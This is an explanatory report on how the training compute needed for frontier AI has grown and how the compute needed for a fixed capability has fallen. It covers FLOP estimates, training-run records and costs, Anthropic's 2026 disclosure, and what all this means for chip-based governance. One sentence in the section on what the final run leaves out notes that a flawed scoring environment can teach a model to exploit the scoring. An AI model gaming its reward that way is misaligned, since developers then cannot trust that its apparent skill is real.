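# How the compute barrier to frontier AI has shifted since 2012, and who can cause harm as a result

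## What the compute barrier is and why policy came to rest on it

The compute barrier is the amount of computing work a developer needs to do to produce an AI model of a given ability. This work is called "compute" and is measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip use. Since about 2012, when researchers took up graphics chips for training neural networks, the leading developers have put far more compute into each new generation of their best models. Over the same period, the compute needed to match an older model has dropped steeply. Governments have come to treat access to compute as a way to control who gets dangerous AI, so they restrict exports of advanced chips and attach legal duties to very large training runs. How well these policies can work depends on which actors can reach which harmful capabilities, by which route, and how long after the leading developers.

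### How developers make a model, and how they count the compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", arranged in a fixed structure. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge quantity of text through the model, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Later stages make the model useful. They include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model is called inference.

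The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For pretraining there is a simple rule:

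training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations for each parameter at each token. Computing the guess (the "forward pass") takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters (the "backward pass") takes about 4 more. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on model design, splits these into 2 for carrying the error back through the network and 2 for calculating the change to the parameter. The rule goes back to an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which left out a term that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. That term was negligible for the models in the paper, but leaving it out makes the rule's figure too low for very long texts.

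An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the rule to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. On A100 chips running at half their top speed, that would take roughly 134,000 chip-hours, or less than six days on a thousand chips. Another model has only 0.6 billion parameters but took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a direct trade-off between parameters and training text for a fixed amount of compute.

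Inference takes far less compute than training because it needs only the forward pass. A thousand-token answer from the 3.8-billion-parameter model takes about 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP, a ten-billionth of the compute used to train it.

Many recent models are harder to regulate by this number because they are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains that for these models the rule should use the number of parameters active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, so using the total would overstate the compute about 33-fold.

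The other complication is which compute to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of (apart from a small robotics model). That advice is now dated, because a count that stops at pretraining leaves out more than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

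The European Commission counts more broadly. If a developer privately generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. But the Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments. In distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs, they can also leave out the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model. A distilled model can therefore have a small official compute figure even though its abilities come from a very large training run.

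### Two barriers that move in opposite directions

"The compute it takes to build advanced AI" can mean the compute needed to build the most capable model at a given date (the frontier) or the compute needed at that date to reach a level of performance that stays the same over time (a fixed capability). The claims that AI is becoming ruinously expensive and that anyone will soon be able to build it can both be right, because the first is usually about the frontier and the second is usually about a fixed capability.

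Heim and Pilz give an example of the falling cost in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More recently, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that performs on a par with the 49-billion-active-parameter model above while activating only 8 or 16 billion parameters. By the factor-of-six rule, each training token then takes a third as much compute or less, though the saving on the whole run also depends on how many tokens each model was trained on.

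Costs like these fall for two reasons. Chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better methods and data get more capability out of each operation (the field calls this algorithmic efficiency). Neither improvement limits what the leading developer spends, because it can use every efficiency gain and still increase its budget as long as more compute keeps improving capability. Heim and Pilz call the falling cost of a given level of performance the access effect, and the rising performance available for a given budget the performance effect.

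An example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Suppose that cheaper chips and better methods together make each dollar three times as productive every year, and that the leading developer also doubles its budget every year. After two years, the leader's original model costs a ninth as much to train. The leader is also spending four times as much, so its newest model has 36 times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency). A follower whose budget stays at a tenth of the leader's original budget can match the original model after a little over two years, but by then the leader's newest model has more than forty times as much effective compute. The follower eventually matches each of the leader's models but never gets near the newest one.

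Real rates differ from these and are disputed, and the calculation assumes that the follower learns of every improvement as soon as the leader does. For policy, the structure of the calculation matters more than the exact rates. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, the leading developer reaches that level first, and the falling cost of a fixed capability then determines how long everyone else takes to reach it.

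### Why policy writers chose compute

Building AI takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how compute came to look like the decisive input. Researchers at Baidu and then OpenAI found that performance improved predictably as models, datasets and compute budgets grew together. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training text, which strengthened the belief that the budget limited what a developer could achieve. Other papers reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly above a certain model size, which gave people reason to worry about who might build models that large. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan had already argued in 2020 that compute gave the United States a lasting advantage, because advanced chips come from few places and governments can control their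 export.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the full case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin by noting that data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost, while chips are physical objects. They argue that compute has four properties that are useful for governance.

It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and it sits in a large building that needs permits and a grid connection. (Finding the building does not reveal what the chips inside are computing, as the paper concedes.)

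Access to compute can be controlled because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same hour of the same chip. Algorithms are much harder to control. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of talent.

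The supply chain for compute is also concentrated, so a government that can influence a few firms can influence the world's supply. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of those chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips at the time of the paper.

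Heim and Koessler add the practical advantage that a developer or regulator can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities requires a model to test. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats detectability, excludability and quantifiability as the reasons to govern AI through compute, but finds that the American, British and European approaches have all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

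Governments could instead regulate how people use models, as most product law does. Sastry and colleagues think this is necessary but not enough to prevent the most serious harms. Running a single copy of a model takes little compute, so authorities would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or hostile states would ignore the rules. Training still takes enough compute for authorities to detect it.

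### The comparison with fissile material

This way of thinking draws on nuclear nonproliferation, which works largely by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to build a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them compare chips to fissile material. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its member states would share the benefits of AI and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-member states.

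Sastry and colleagues compare the supply chains for uranium and chips step by step. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or weapons material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models. Each chain is slow and expensive, and inspectors could in principle watch it at several points. The match is loose, since a chip processes data, which makes it more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Compute even looks easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters monitor have between 6 and 59 each.

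Chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up, and a capable model has many more uses than highly enriched uranium. A more fundamental difference is that a trained model can be copied. A spy can copy the design of a bomb, but a state with the design still has to obtain the material, which has usually been the hard part. The expensive product of AI training is a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file skips the training run and needs only enough compute for inference. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to a public release of weights. They take this as a reason for strong security and for having rules in place before dangerous weights become available.

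Nuclear history also gives little reason to expect secrecy to work. Hatz cites Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even with protection of that standard, an AI project's key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

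### The argument as three premises

Without the nuclear imagery, the case for preventing harm by limiting access to compute rests on three premises:

1. Dangerous capability takes large compute.
2. Large compute can be seen and withheld.
3. Capability stays with those who have the compute.

If all three hold, a government or alliance that controls the supply of chips also controls who can do the gravest kinds of harm with AI. The argument depends on all three. Even if dangerous models do take enormous runs and inspectors can spot every such run, a single leaked model file would still give the capability to someone who never trained anything.

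Few people accept the premises without reservation. Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and methods to make risky capabilities possible on hardware too ordinary to govern, and they suggest that compute policy may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. Gupta and Reddie reject the argument outright. They use the term "LLM mirage" for the belief that danger depends mainly on training compute and that restricting compute is therefore enough. They cite small, specialised military systems as counterexamples, such as the models with only millions of parameters that Ukraine's forces run on modest hardware.

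Several kinds of evidence could settle whether these premises hold. Records of training runs, statistical estimates of efficiency, and experiments that retrain models with old and new methods bear on the first premise, because they show how much compute a capability takes and how that amount changes. They also bear on the second, because a training run that uses little enough compute is hard to detect. Chip rental prices and attempts to pool scattered hardware test the same two premises from the perspective of someone trying to obtain compute. Distillation and the release of open weights bear on the third. Theoretical work on whether small developers catch up and tests of what particular actors can do with particular models bear on both the first and the third. The record of export controls tests the second most directly. Legal thresholds and proposed caps on training depend on all three.

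## Records of training runs: compute, data and money from 2012 to 2026

AlexNet, the image classifier that convinced many researchers to train neural networks on graphics chips, trained in five to six days on two consumer gaming cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported enough detail in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) to estimate the compute in two ways. The first is to count operations. The network processed 1.2 million images about 90 times. A forward pass on one image takes roughly 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP, and training takes about three times as much, so the run took about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second is to multiply the cards' speed by the training time. Their combined top speed was about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second. If we assume they averaged 30% of that, the total is again about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

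The factor-of-six rule is enough to estimate the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper doesn't report a cost, but Chuan Li of the cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that renting the chips would have cost $4.6 million.

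OpenAI stopped publishing these details with GPT-4 in 2023. The usual figures for that model come from Patel and Wong (2023), a report for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis based on unnamed sources. They described about 25,000 A100 chips running for roughly three months on 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The largest run that outsiders know of trained Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's cost at around $500 million.

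| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 4.5 × 10^17 | 1.2 million images, about 90 passes | 2 Nvidia GTX 580 cards, 5–6 days | about $1,000 to buy the cards |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 300 billion tokens | Nvidia V100 chips, number undisclosed | about $4.6 million in rent |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25, unconfirmed | about 13 trillion tokens, unconfirmed | about 25,000 A100s, unconfirmed | about $40 million for hardware and energy |
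| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | under 10^26 | undisclosed | undisclosed | "a few tens of millions" of dollars |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | undisclosed | xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis | about $500 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10^26 each | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

The costs in the last column are only roughly comparable. The $40 million for GPT-4 comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which charges a run only for the share of the chips' working life that the run uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a figure that may well cover more than the final run.

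### Growth in compute, money and data

Between AlexNet and Grok 4, the compute in the largest runs grew about a billion-fold in under thirteen years, or roughly fivefold a year. Statistical studies of larger sets of runs give similar rates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems going back to the 1950s. It reports that training compute doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, in step with improvements in chips, and about every six months after that. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of 5 times a year (90% interval 4 to 6), a doubling every 5.2 months.

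Developers achieved this with more chips, better chips and longer runs. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that source of growth is close to its end. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months would usually do better to start later with better chips and methods. If Epoch's trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years.

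Spending has grown more slowly than compute because each dollar buys more computation every year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and they projected runs costing over a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI now estimates 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with its other figures, in which compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, implying that costs grow about 3.4 times a year. Growth from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 would put the cost of a run in mid-2025 at about $300 million at the older rate and about $740 million at the newer one. Grok 4's cost of $500 million falls between the two.

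Training data grew along with compute. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the Chinchilla paper, found that about twenty is best for a developer with a fixed compute budget. Under this rule, data and parameters should grow at the same rate, so a fivefold increase in compute requires a little over twice as much data. Developers have since trained small models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3.

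That is a substantial share of all existing text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can repeat data or use models to generate more. Both work to some extent, but generating data takes compute that can easily be left out of estimates based on the final training run.

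The growth rate of the largest training runs is also an imperfect measure of how fast compute has grown for the most capable models. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold yearly growth over that period would have meant more than fifty times GPT-4's compute. The largest runs often produced models that were not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its competitors.

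The clearest case is GPT-5, which Epoch concluded OpenAI had very likely trained on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. From about September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, made post-training (everything after pretraining) much more productive. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same overall performance with $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

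Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary. Developers had been scaling post-training so quickly (perhaps tenfold every four months) that it would soon take a large part of the whole budget, and any further increase would then require larger runs. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### How outsiders estimate an undisclosed run

Most of these figures for recent models are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill in the numbers that developers withhold. If they know the model's structure and the amount of data, they count operations. If they know the chips and the running time, they multiply chip-time by top speed and by utilisation, the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve in practice (usually 30% to 50% for large runs). For an early OpenAI image model, they took the reported 2,500 chip-days on V100s, assumed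 a number format and 30% utilisation, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

With neither kind of information, they can estimate compute from test scores. They plot score against compute on many benchmarks for models whose compute is known, then find the amount of compute that would match the scores of the model whose compute is undisclosed. They have to assume that its developer was about as efficient as the developers of the other models. A developer with better methods will get higher scores from the same amount of compute, so the estimate will be too high.

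Epoch labels its compute estimates by confidence and gives each label a 90% range. A "confident" estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labelled speculative because it rests on secondhand reports. Its range runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's, though few people who follow the subject are that uncertain about GPT-4. Growth rates are more reliable than any single estimate because errors in different directions partly cancel out. An error shared by all the estimates would not cancel out. For example, if leading developers became more efficient than outsiders realised, every recent estimate would be too high.

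### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many considerably less. Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier. Kaplan made the statement in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article about how developers might agree to slow down. The article also included Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. McCandlish added that people outside the company generally overestimate its training compute.

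If the estimate for Grok 4 is about right, some of the leading models of 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute that xAI used to train it in 2025. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

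An earlier statement from the company is consistent with this one. Willison (2025) reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic could therefore have used four times as much compute for its next models and stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

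The disclosure gives no figure for any particular model, and readers disagreed within hours about how much it covers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took it to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly stay within 10^26 FLOP, and added that McCandlish had confirmed that the number includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who has published many such estimates, replied that the claim concerns "most" of the year's releases, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could exceed 10^26 FLOP. He thought Opus 5.5 probably did too, and guessed that the models below that threshold included some versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8.

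Nesov's reading is closer to the wording. "Most" refers to the number of releases, and a developer releases many smaller models for each of its largest. The claim also excludes Anthropic's unreleased models. 机器之心 lists three of these, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is Anthropic's strongest. Still, the statement that some frontier-advancing models fell below 10^26 holds on either reading, and it led Nesov to revise his own numbers.

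He had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The factor-of-six rule gives that figure for 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these two seemingly small changes cut the estimate to a quarter. He had checked the old numbers against what Anthropic might plausibly earn from running the model, but the new ones also fit if he assumes that its chips run less efficiently, so the check does little to pin down the compute.

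It is also unclear which training runs to count. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from an early version of Mythos. If so, the figure for Opus may leave out the larger run that produced that early version.

The disclosure may not apply to other developers either. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their numbers. OpenAI or Google may need larger training runs for similar results, and a developer trying to catch up without Anthropic's methods almost certainly would.

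A training run of 10^26 FLOP is far beyond a criminal group or a university department, but many companies and a good number of governments could pay for one. It takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 25,000 chips running for nearly four months. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be around $140 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of them. A run of this size would occupy less than 0.2% of the world total.

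Even if Nesov is right about the strongest models, the compute needed to match them may not stay above the line for long. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since make training about three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would then need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

### What the final run leaves out

To train a frontier model, a company with $140 million and 25,000 chips would still need to know which model design and mixture of data to use. Developers learn this by testing new designs and mixtures on small models, checking whether any gains persist as the models grow, and then doing larger trial runs, called derisking runs, before they commit to the final one.

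Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that, or a tenth, went into the final training runs of models it released, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Both figures are rough. Epoch reached the $5 billion by combining two items from press reports of OpenAI's finances, and had to guess how many years the company spreads the cost of one of them over. It worked out the $500 million from estimates of what each released model cost to train. Even if the final runs had cost twice as much, they would have been only a fifth of the total.

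Some of the other nine-tenths went to failures. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that was released under a lower version number.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are tasks where a program can score the model's attempts, such as a piece of broken software with tests that show whether the model has repaired it. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心, and a flaw in the scoring of even one can teach the model to exploit the scoring or misbehave in other ways. People have to design the environments and keep checking them. Each attempt also takes compute, and a larger model needs more of it. Epoch cited the shortage of such environments and of good post-training data as one reason OpenAI could not simply apply its new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

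Text can also be expensive. In its February 2024 IPO filing, Reddit valued its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about fifty times what a training run like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's seems to have cost, though the settlement was more a penalty for piracy than a market price for books.

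Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. More recent figures suggest that compute has the larger share. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in 2025. Compute of all kinds made up 57% to 70% of their spending. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI based these numbers on press reports of the company's own projections and could not separate staff costs from the remaining $2.9 billion.

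In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for chips and the infrastructure around them came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. At the prices above, the spending from that quarter would pay for about seventy runs of 10^26 FLOP. However, much of the money goes on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that research and inference each took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If Anthropic divides its compute the same way, its research budget for the quarter would still cover about thirty-five such runs.

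Anthropic has multiplied its spending on compute while most of its final training runs have stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. The compute barrier is much higher for working out how to build the next model than for the final run that builds it.

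Epoch AI observes that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The saving depends on how much the competitor can learn from papers, released models, former employees or theft. A developer that learned nothing would have to repeat much of the search. The first of the three premises, that dangerous capability takes large compute, is therefore more likely to hold for the first developer to reach a capability than for those that follow.

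Records of training runs show what leading companies spent, not how little those later developers could manage with. The companies were in a hurry, used the methods they had, and had commercial aims, such as making a model cheap to run, that someone who only wanted the capability would not share. Their spending is therefore an upper limit on what the result required, and the actual requirement can be much lower. Someone who knew every detail of the GPT-4.5 run when OpenAI released the model in February 2025 could not have known that, by August, about a tenth of the pretraining would be enough.

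## Statistical estimates of how fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Researchers compare many models of different ages and sizes to estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. Their estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it arises because the studies measure different things.

### Effective compute and the two ways to measure efficiency

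Effective compute counts a gain in algorithmic efficiency as if it were extra operations:

effective compute = C × G(t)

Here C is the training compute and G(t) is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, when G equals 1. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to one of 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of the reference date.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, derive G from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper, which predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and its training data:

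L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the errors that come from having too few parameters and too little data, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate. They then suppose that each parameter and each token does more work with every passing year:

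N_eff = N × e^(a(t − t₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(t − t₀))

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. G(t) is therefore e^((a + b)(t − t₀)), so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

Researchers can measure a gain in efficiency as the compute it saves at a fixed score, or as the rise in score at fixed compute. The saving contributes to what Heim and Pilz call the access effect, and the rise in score to what they call the performance effect. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how much the score rises as compute increases. Where extra compute raises the score only slightly, even a small rise in score is equivalent to a very large increase in compute. This conversion is the weak point of the most widely used recent estimate.

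### Image recognition and early language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and compared how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. They found, as Ho and colleagues report, that the requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. AlexNet took about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2019 model needed only about 10^16. This estimate depends less on a fitted curve than any other here, but it covers only one task at one modest level of performance. A 2022 regression by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave a faster rate for image recognition, with the compute requirement halving every nine months.

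For language models, Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and kept the roughly 231 with enough information. Each had a measured loss on text from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They tried about 90 versions of their equation, testing each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The common figure of "3-fold a year" comes from this study.

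The estimate uses data that stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning. Progress was also uneven within that period. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

The estimated rate, extended over nine years, implies that methods in 2023 were about 22,000 times as efficient as in 2014. Ho and colleagues note that they never directly observe a saving of even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model large enough to make the comparison. They add that their results are not compelling evidence that someone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one, which is what a follower with very little hardware would need to do.

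### Putting many tests on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia is a poor guide to whether a model can repair software or solve a chemistry problem. Benchmarks test such skills more directly, but models soon get nearly everything right on each one, so no single benchmark covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C_m, and the benchmark's difficulty, D_b:

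score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how steeply it rises on benchmark b. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

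To get from capability to compute, they use a second equation:

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of several sizes made in the same way. Three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods and data would therefore have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with no increase in compute, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Equivalently, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

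Because of this division, the result depends heavily on k. With the k from Llama 2 alone (0.20), the saving is 4-fold. With the k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), it is 20-fold, and the researchers don't know why that family differs. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When they used the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got 9-fold (range 3-fold to 40-fold). In an appendix, they compare models with similar capability more directly and get a median of about 10-fold (range 2-fold to 400-fold). The central estimates all exceed the old 3-fold figure, but every range includes it.

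### The dispute over 60-fold a year

In late 2025 a LessWrong contributor left out the second equation and looked only at catching up, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), the contributor picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them over time. The slope of the line is the rate at which the lowest known compute needed to reach that level falls.

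The weighted average across the levels is 57-fold a year, which the contributor rounded to 60, and the median is 16-fold. After considering other evidence, the contributor gave a best guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to the compute requirement falling about 40-fold a year. But it also reasons at length before answering, so it takes more compute to use than the older model, which offsets part of the saving in training.

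A commenter objected that the result depended on inefficient starting points. Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match their scores with less. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but training methods had not become ten times as efficient in that week.

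The contributor reran the analysis without the two suspect models. The average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. But the average still depends heavily on outliers. At the 45 level, compute fell at a rate equivalent to 30,000-fold a year, based on less than seven months of data. Dropping that level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold, and also dropping the 25 level, where the rate was 210-fold, lowers it to about 17-fold. The three levels with more than two years of data have rates of 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold. Even the first two may be too high, because GPT-4 sets the starting point for all three levels and weaker models missing from the data had probably reached the lower levels earlier.

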